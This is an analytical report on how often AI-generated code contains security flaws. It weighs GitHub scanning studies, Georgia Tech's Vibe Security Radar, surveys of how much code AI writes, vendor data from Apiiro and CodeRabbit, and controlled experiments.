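Programmers sometimes leave a comment such as "written with ChatGPT" above code they got from a chatbot. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) searched for such comments on GitHub, the largest public host of software projects. The search terms combined six words, such as "by", "with" and "using", with the names of four tools: ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Amazon CodeWhisperer and Tabnine.

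The search returned 82,413 files. Removing duplicates, documentation and unsuitable languages left 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. In 586 of those, the phrase was not in a comment, often because "from" belonged to a line that imports a library. Schreiber and Tippe ran the scanner CodeQL and found at least one listed type of flaw in 861 (12.1%) of the other 7,117 files. The rate was 16–19% in Python, about 9% in JavaScript and 3–7% in TypeScript.

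The people who published these files may have corrected the AI's code first or added mistakes to it. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the first flaw came a median of 43 lines below it, in files that averaged only about 160 lines, so a person may well have written some of the flawed lines.

CodeQL's count of 4,241 findings could be too low or too high. The scanner can miss most of the flaws that a human inspector finds, as the SecurityEval results showed. Some of the findings are also barely security flaws, such as a Python program that never closes a file it has opened. Schreiber and Tippe also warn that people who credit an AI tool may be unusual, since many could be students or beginners.

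The paper came out in October 2025, but the searches date from February 2024. Over 90% of the files were credited to ChatGPT, which was then little more than a year old. The results therefore cover code that people copied from early chatbots, before reasoning models and coding agents were widely used.

The paper's comparison of tools is unreliable. It recommends Copilot over ChatGPT for Python because Copilot's code had one flaw per 1,739 lines and ChatGPT's had one per 399. But dividing the paper's totals gives one flaw per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the ranking. The same calculation also reverses the rankings for the other two languages. The published figures may be averages over individual files. Only 42 Copilot files had any flaw, so neither ranking is a good reason to choose a tool.

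Newer code from agents has a similar overall rate of flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 675 AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes to a project) related to security. The scanner Semgrep found new problems in 104 of them, or 15.4%. The most common was a regular expression that an attacker can make extremely slow, which also appeared in the experiments with security instructions. Semgrep raises many false alarms, and not all of this code went into use, since some of the pull requests were still open or had been rejected.

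### Published vulnerabilities traced back to AI tools

A second approach starts from flaws that people have already found and published. The Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech, an American university, runs a public tracker that looks for an AI tool at the origin of each one. Vibe Security Radar works backwards through a project's history, which consists of commits, or recorded changes to the code:

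1. It collects security advisories, the public notices that describe a flaw, and looks for the commit that fixed it.
2. It checks which earlier commit last changed the lines that the fix altered.
3. It searches that earlier commit for an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author or the email address of a bot.
4. A language model reads the fix and the earlier commit and judges whether the commit really introduced the flaw.

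The fourth step removes commits that only happened to change the same file. The second step can go wrong when a fix only adds a missing check, because there may be no faulty line to trace.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* dashboard lists 78 cases for the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Georgia Tech's 13 April 2026 article *Bad Vibes* gives the more widely quoted figure of 74. Neither page explains the difference.

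The dashboard also counts 46,831 scanned advisories, but the Radar can trace only those that came with a fix, which are 24% of the total, or about 11,200. The 78 cases are 0.7% of these, but that figure is not AI's share, because the Radar can't detect AI code without a signature. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, made this point in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, calling the count a lower bound and not a ratio.

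Zhao estimates the true number at five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700 cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The estimate relies on projects like OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. Zhao believes AI wrote much of it, but its developers removed most of the AI signatures, and the Radar could confirm only about 20 cases. The estimate is a guess based on a few heavily AI-written projects, which may not resemble other projects.

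OpenClaw also accounts for five of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard. Only one of the ten, a cross-site scripting flaw in a program called Anchorr, is a type that Veracode tests for. Most of the others let someone bypass a permission check or reach files and network addresses that should be off limits. In one case, OpenClaw identified trusted users by display name, so an attacker could pass as one by adopting that user's name. Veracode's test excludes most mistakes of this kind.

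Georgia Tech found about 18 cases in seven months of 2025, then 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The monthly average rose from under three in the 2025 period to almost 19 in the first three months of 2026. If AI tools write more code, the number of flaws will grow even when the code is no less safe than before.

Signatures have also become more common, whether because people use AI more or because more tools sign their work. *A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026) found that the share of commits with an explicit sign of AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, across 5,682 repositories behind widely used open-source software. The average was 4.13% for the first half of 2026, and the published figures imply about 1% for the last five months of 2025 if the number of commits per month was steady. That fourfold rise would account for a good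 part of the Radar's roughly sevenfold rise, though the two cover different projects, and a flaw may go unnoticed for months.

More people and more AI tools may also be looking for flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) counted GitHub advisories in which the fix, rather than the flaw, showed traces of AI. It found 36 from 2025 and 431 from the first nine months of 2026. If AI also helps find flaws, it will increase the number of published vulnerabilities in both old and new code.

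The Radar's breakdown by tool is also hard to interpret. Claude Code appears most often, but Zhao notes that it always leaves a signature, while Copilot's suggestions inside an editor leave none.

### How much code AI writes

Veracode bases its argument about scale on an estimate that AI writes roughly half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. It gives no source for the figure in its announcements. The Next Web dropped the restriction to those organisations and ran the headline "AI writes half our code now".

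The closest match is DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (June 2026). DX, which studies the productivity of software teams, asked developers at more than 400 companies how much of their code AI had written without major human rewrites. The average answer was 51.9%, up from 27.4% the quarter before. The figures and date fit Veracode's claim, but Veracode does not cite DX, so the link is only a guess.

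DX treats the 51.9% as an estimate of how much work developers hand to AI rather than a measurement of code. It warns that developers may overstate their AI use if they think their employer judges them on it, and may overlook code written by agents working alone. The figure also nearly doubled in one quarter, which is fast for a real change in habits, although agents did improve quickly in that period.

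Other methods give much lower shares. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes how researchers trained an AI model to recognise AI-written Python and applied it to more than 30 million contributions from about 160,000 developers. The analyst firm RedMonk counted only commits that provably came from AI.

| Source | Code covered | How it identifies AI code | AI share |
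|---|---|---|---|
| DX | Over 400 companies, April–June 2026 | Developers' estimates | 51.9% of code |
| Utrecht University | New functions in the United States, end of 2024 | Trained detector | About a third of functions |
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | 5,682 open-source repositories, first half of 2026 | Explicit signs in commits | 4.13% of commits |
| RedMonk | 15 open-source projects, first half of 2026 | Explicit signs in commits | Under 1% of commits |

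The last two figures are minimums, because many developers use AI without disclosing it. They also cover mature public projects, whose maintainers may accept less AI code than a company that tells its staff to use it. "Half" is plausible for companies that have adopted the tools, but nobody has shown it for software in general.

### More code at the same flaw rate

Whatever the exact share, AI makes it cheaper to produce code. How many more flaws reach users depends on review:

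```
flaws that reach users  =  functions written × flaw rate × (1 - share caught)
```

Take a team whose AI tools write 100 functions a month of the kind Veracode tests. At a flaw rate of 44%, 44 are flawed. If review catches three-quarters of them, 11 flaws reach users. Then the team doubles its output:

| | Functions | Flawed | Caught | Reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 44 | 33 | 11 |
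| After, review catches the same share | 200 | 88 | 66 | 22 |
| After, review catches the same number | 200 | 88 | 33 | 55 |
| After, better review catches 87.5% | 200 | 88 | 77 | 11 |

The claim that twice the code means twice the flaws assumes that reviewers keep up with the extra work, as in the second row. If they have no more time and find no more flaws than before, the number of flaws that reach users rises fivefold. If the team adds a good scanner, that number may not rise at all.

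Review shows some signs of strain. At the companies that DX studied, the median pull request grew from 44 changed lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, a rise of 64%, though DX calls it nearly double. Larger changes are harder to check. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-written code in public projects, considers it unlikely that all such code gets a thorough human review. In its example, Copilot introduced a possible command injection into a program called hysteria2, and a later fix, also written with Copilot's help, removed it.

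Developers may also check AI code less carefully. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues on automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. They found that developers skip critical review of AI-generated code and rate it as more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary.

Veracode also reports in its post that high-risk vulnerabilities across the software it monitors rose 36% in a year. This fits the argument about volume, but the figure includes code written by people and could have risen for other reasons, such as better detection.

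The table is also based on the assumption that people would not otherwise have written the extra code. If AI only takes over functions that people would have written, the number of flaws changes only if AI makes mistakes more or less often than those people. The argument about scale therefore needs a comparison with human programmers.

### Company data on AI-assisted and human code

Two companies have published such comparisons, and both sell products for checking code. One is Apiiro, which offers a platform for managing software security risks. Its *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) covered tens of thousands of repositories and several thousand developers at very large American companies. Developers with AI assistants made three to four times as many commits as their colleagues, but bundled them into fewer, larger pull requests.

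Apiiro's "10x" figure compares the number of new security findings per month. By June 2025, AI-generated code was adding more than 10,000 a month, ten times as many as in December 2024. These findings include insecure code, exposed passwords, risky third-party packages and badly configured cloud services. Apiiro does not state how much AI-generated code the companies produced in either month, and if that amount also grew tenfold, the rate of findings did not change.

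Dividing the title's ten by its four also doesn't show that AI code is two and a half times as risky, because the fourfold figure compares two groups of developers and the tenfold figure, as Apiiro dates it, compares two months. Apiiro makes a more direct comparison in the same post, reporting that AI-assisted developers exposed access keys for Microsoft's Azure cloud nearly twice as often as others. The unit is unclear, however. If Apiiro counted per developer, AI-assisted developers exposed fewer keys per commit, because they made so many more commits.

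In *Our new report* (2025), CodeRabbit, which sells an AI tool that reviews pull requests, compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI with 150 that did not. Those with signs of AI averaged 10.83 issues each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 for the others. Most of these issues were unrelated to security. Security issues were "up to" 2.74 times as common in the pull requests with signs of AI, which is presumably the ratio for the worst category and not for all security issues together.

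CodeRabbit acknowledges that some of its "human" pull requests may contain unmarked AI code. That error would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference could be larger. But if AI-assisted pull requests are longer, that could exaggerate the difference, because CodeRabbit's announcement reports issues per pull request and mentions no correction for length. At the same rate of issues per line, an AI-assisted change 1.7 times as long would have 1.7 times as many issues. The two groups may also differ in the projects and people involved.

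Apiiro and CodeRabbit report different results for ordinary bugs. Apiiro found that logic errors in AI-written code fell by more than 60%, while CodeRabbit found that they were 75% more common in AI pull requests than in human ones. Both could be right, because Apiiro's figure may describe a change over time. But neither company's data is enough to show whether AI makes a given programmer's code less secure.

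### Experiments with a control group

To measure how AI help affects security, researchers have to give comparable programmers the same tasks and let only some of them use AI. Schreiber and Tippe cite two such studies and report opposite results. Perry and colleagues found that participants who used Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, introduced more security flaws than the control group and were more confident in their solutions. Schreiber and Tippe say that Sandoval and colleagues found better security among participants with AI help, but Sandoval and colleagues themselves concluded more cautiously that the assistant had little effect on security in their tasks, which were in C.

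The finding on confidence matters for review because people who trust their code have less reason to check it. Otherwise the two experiments are of limited use for judging current tools, since an agent in 2026 may write a whole feature that nobody reads. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, participants asked Codex for code in a separate box and could copy its answers, while the assistant in Sandoval and colleagues' experiment completed code as the programmer typed.

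Veracode did not test human programmers, so the 44% failure rate it measured cannot be compared with a human rate. A programmer given the same half-written function, with no mention of security and no view of the rest of the program, might also log a username without removing the line breaks. Schreiber and Tippe's 12.1% has the same limitation, because they did not scan a matching set of files written without AI.

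Veracode could add a comparison with human programmers at fairly low cost. It already has the 80 tasks and the scanner, so it would only need to recruit programmers, give them the same prompts as the models, and scan their code.
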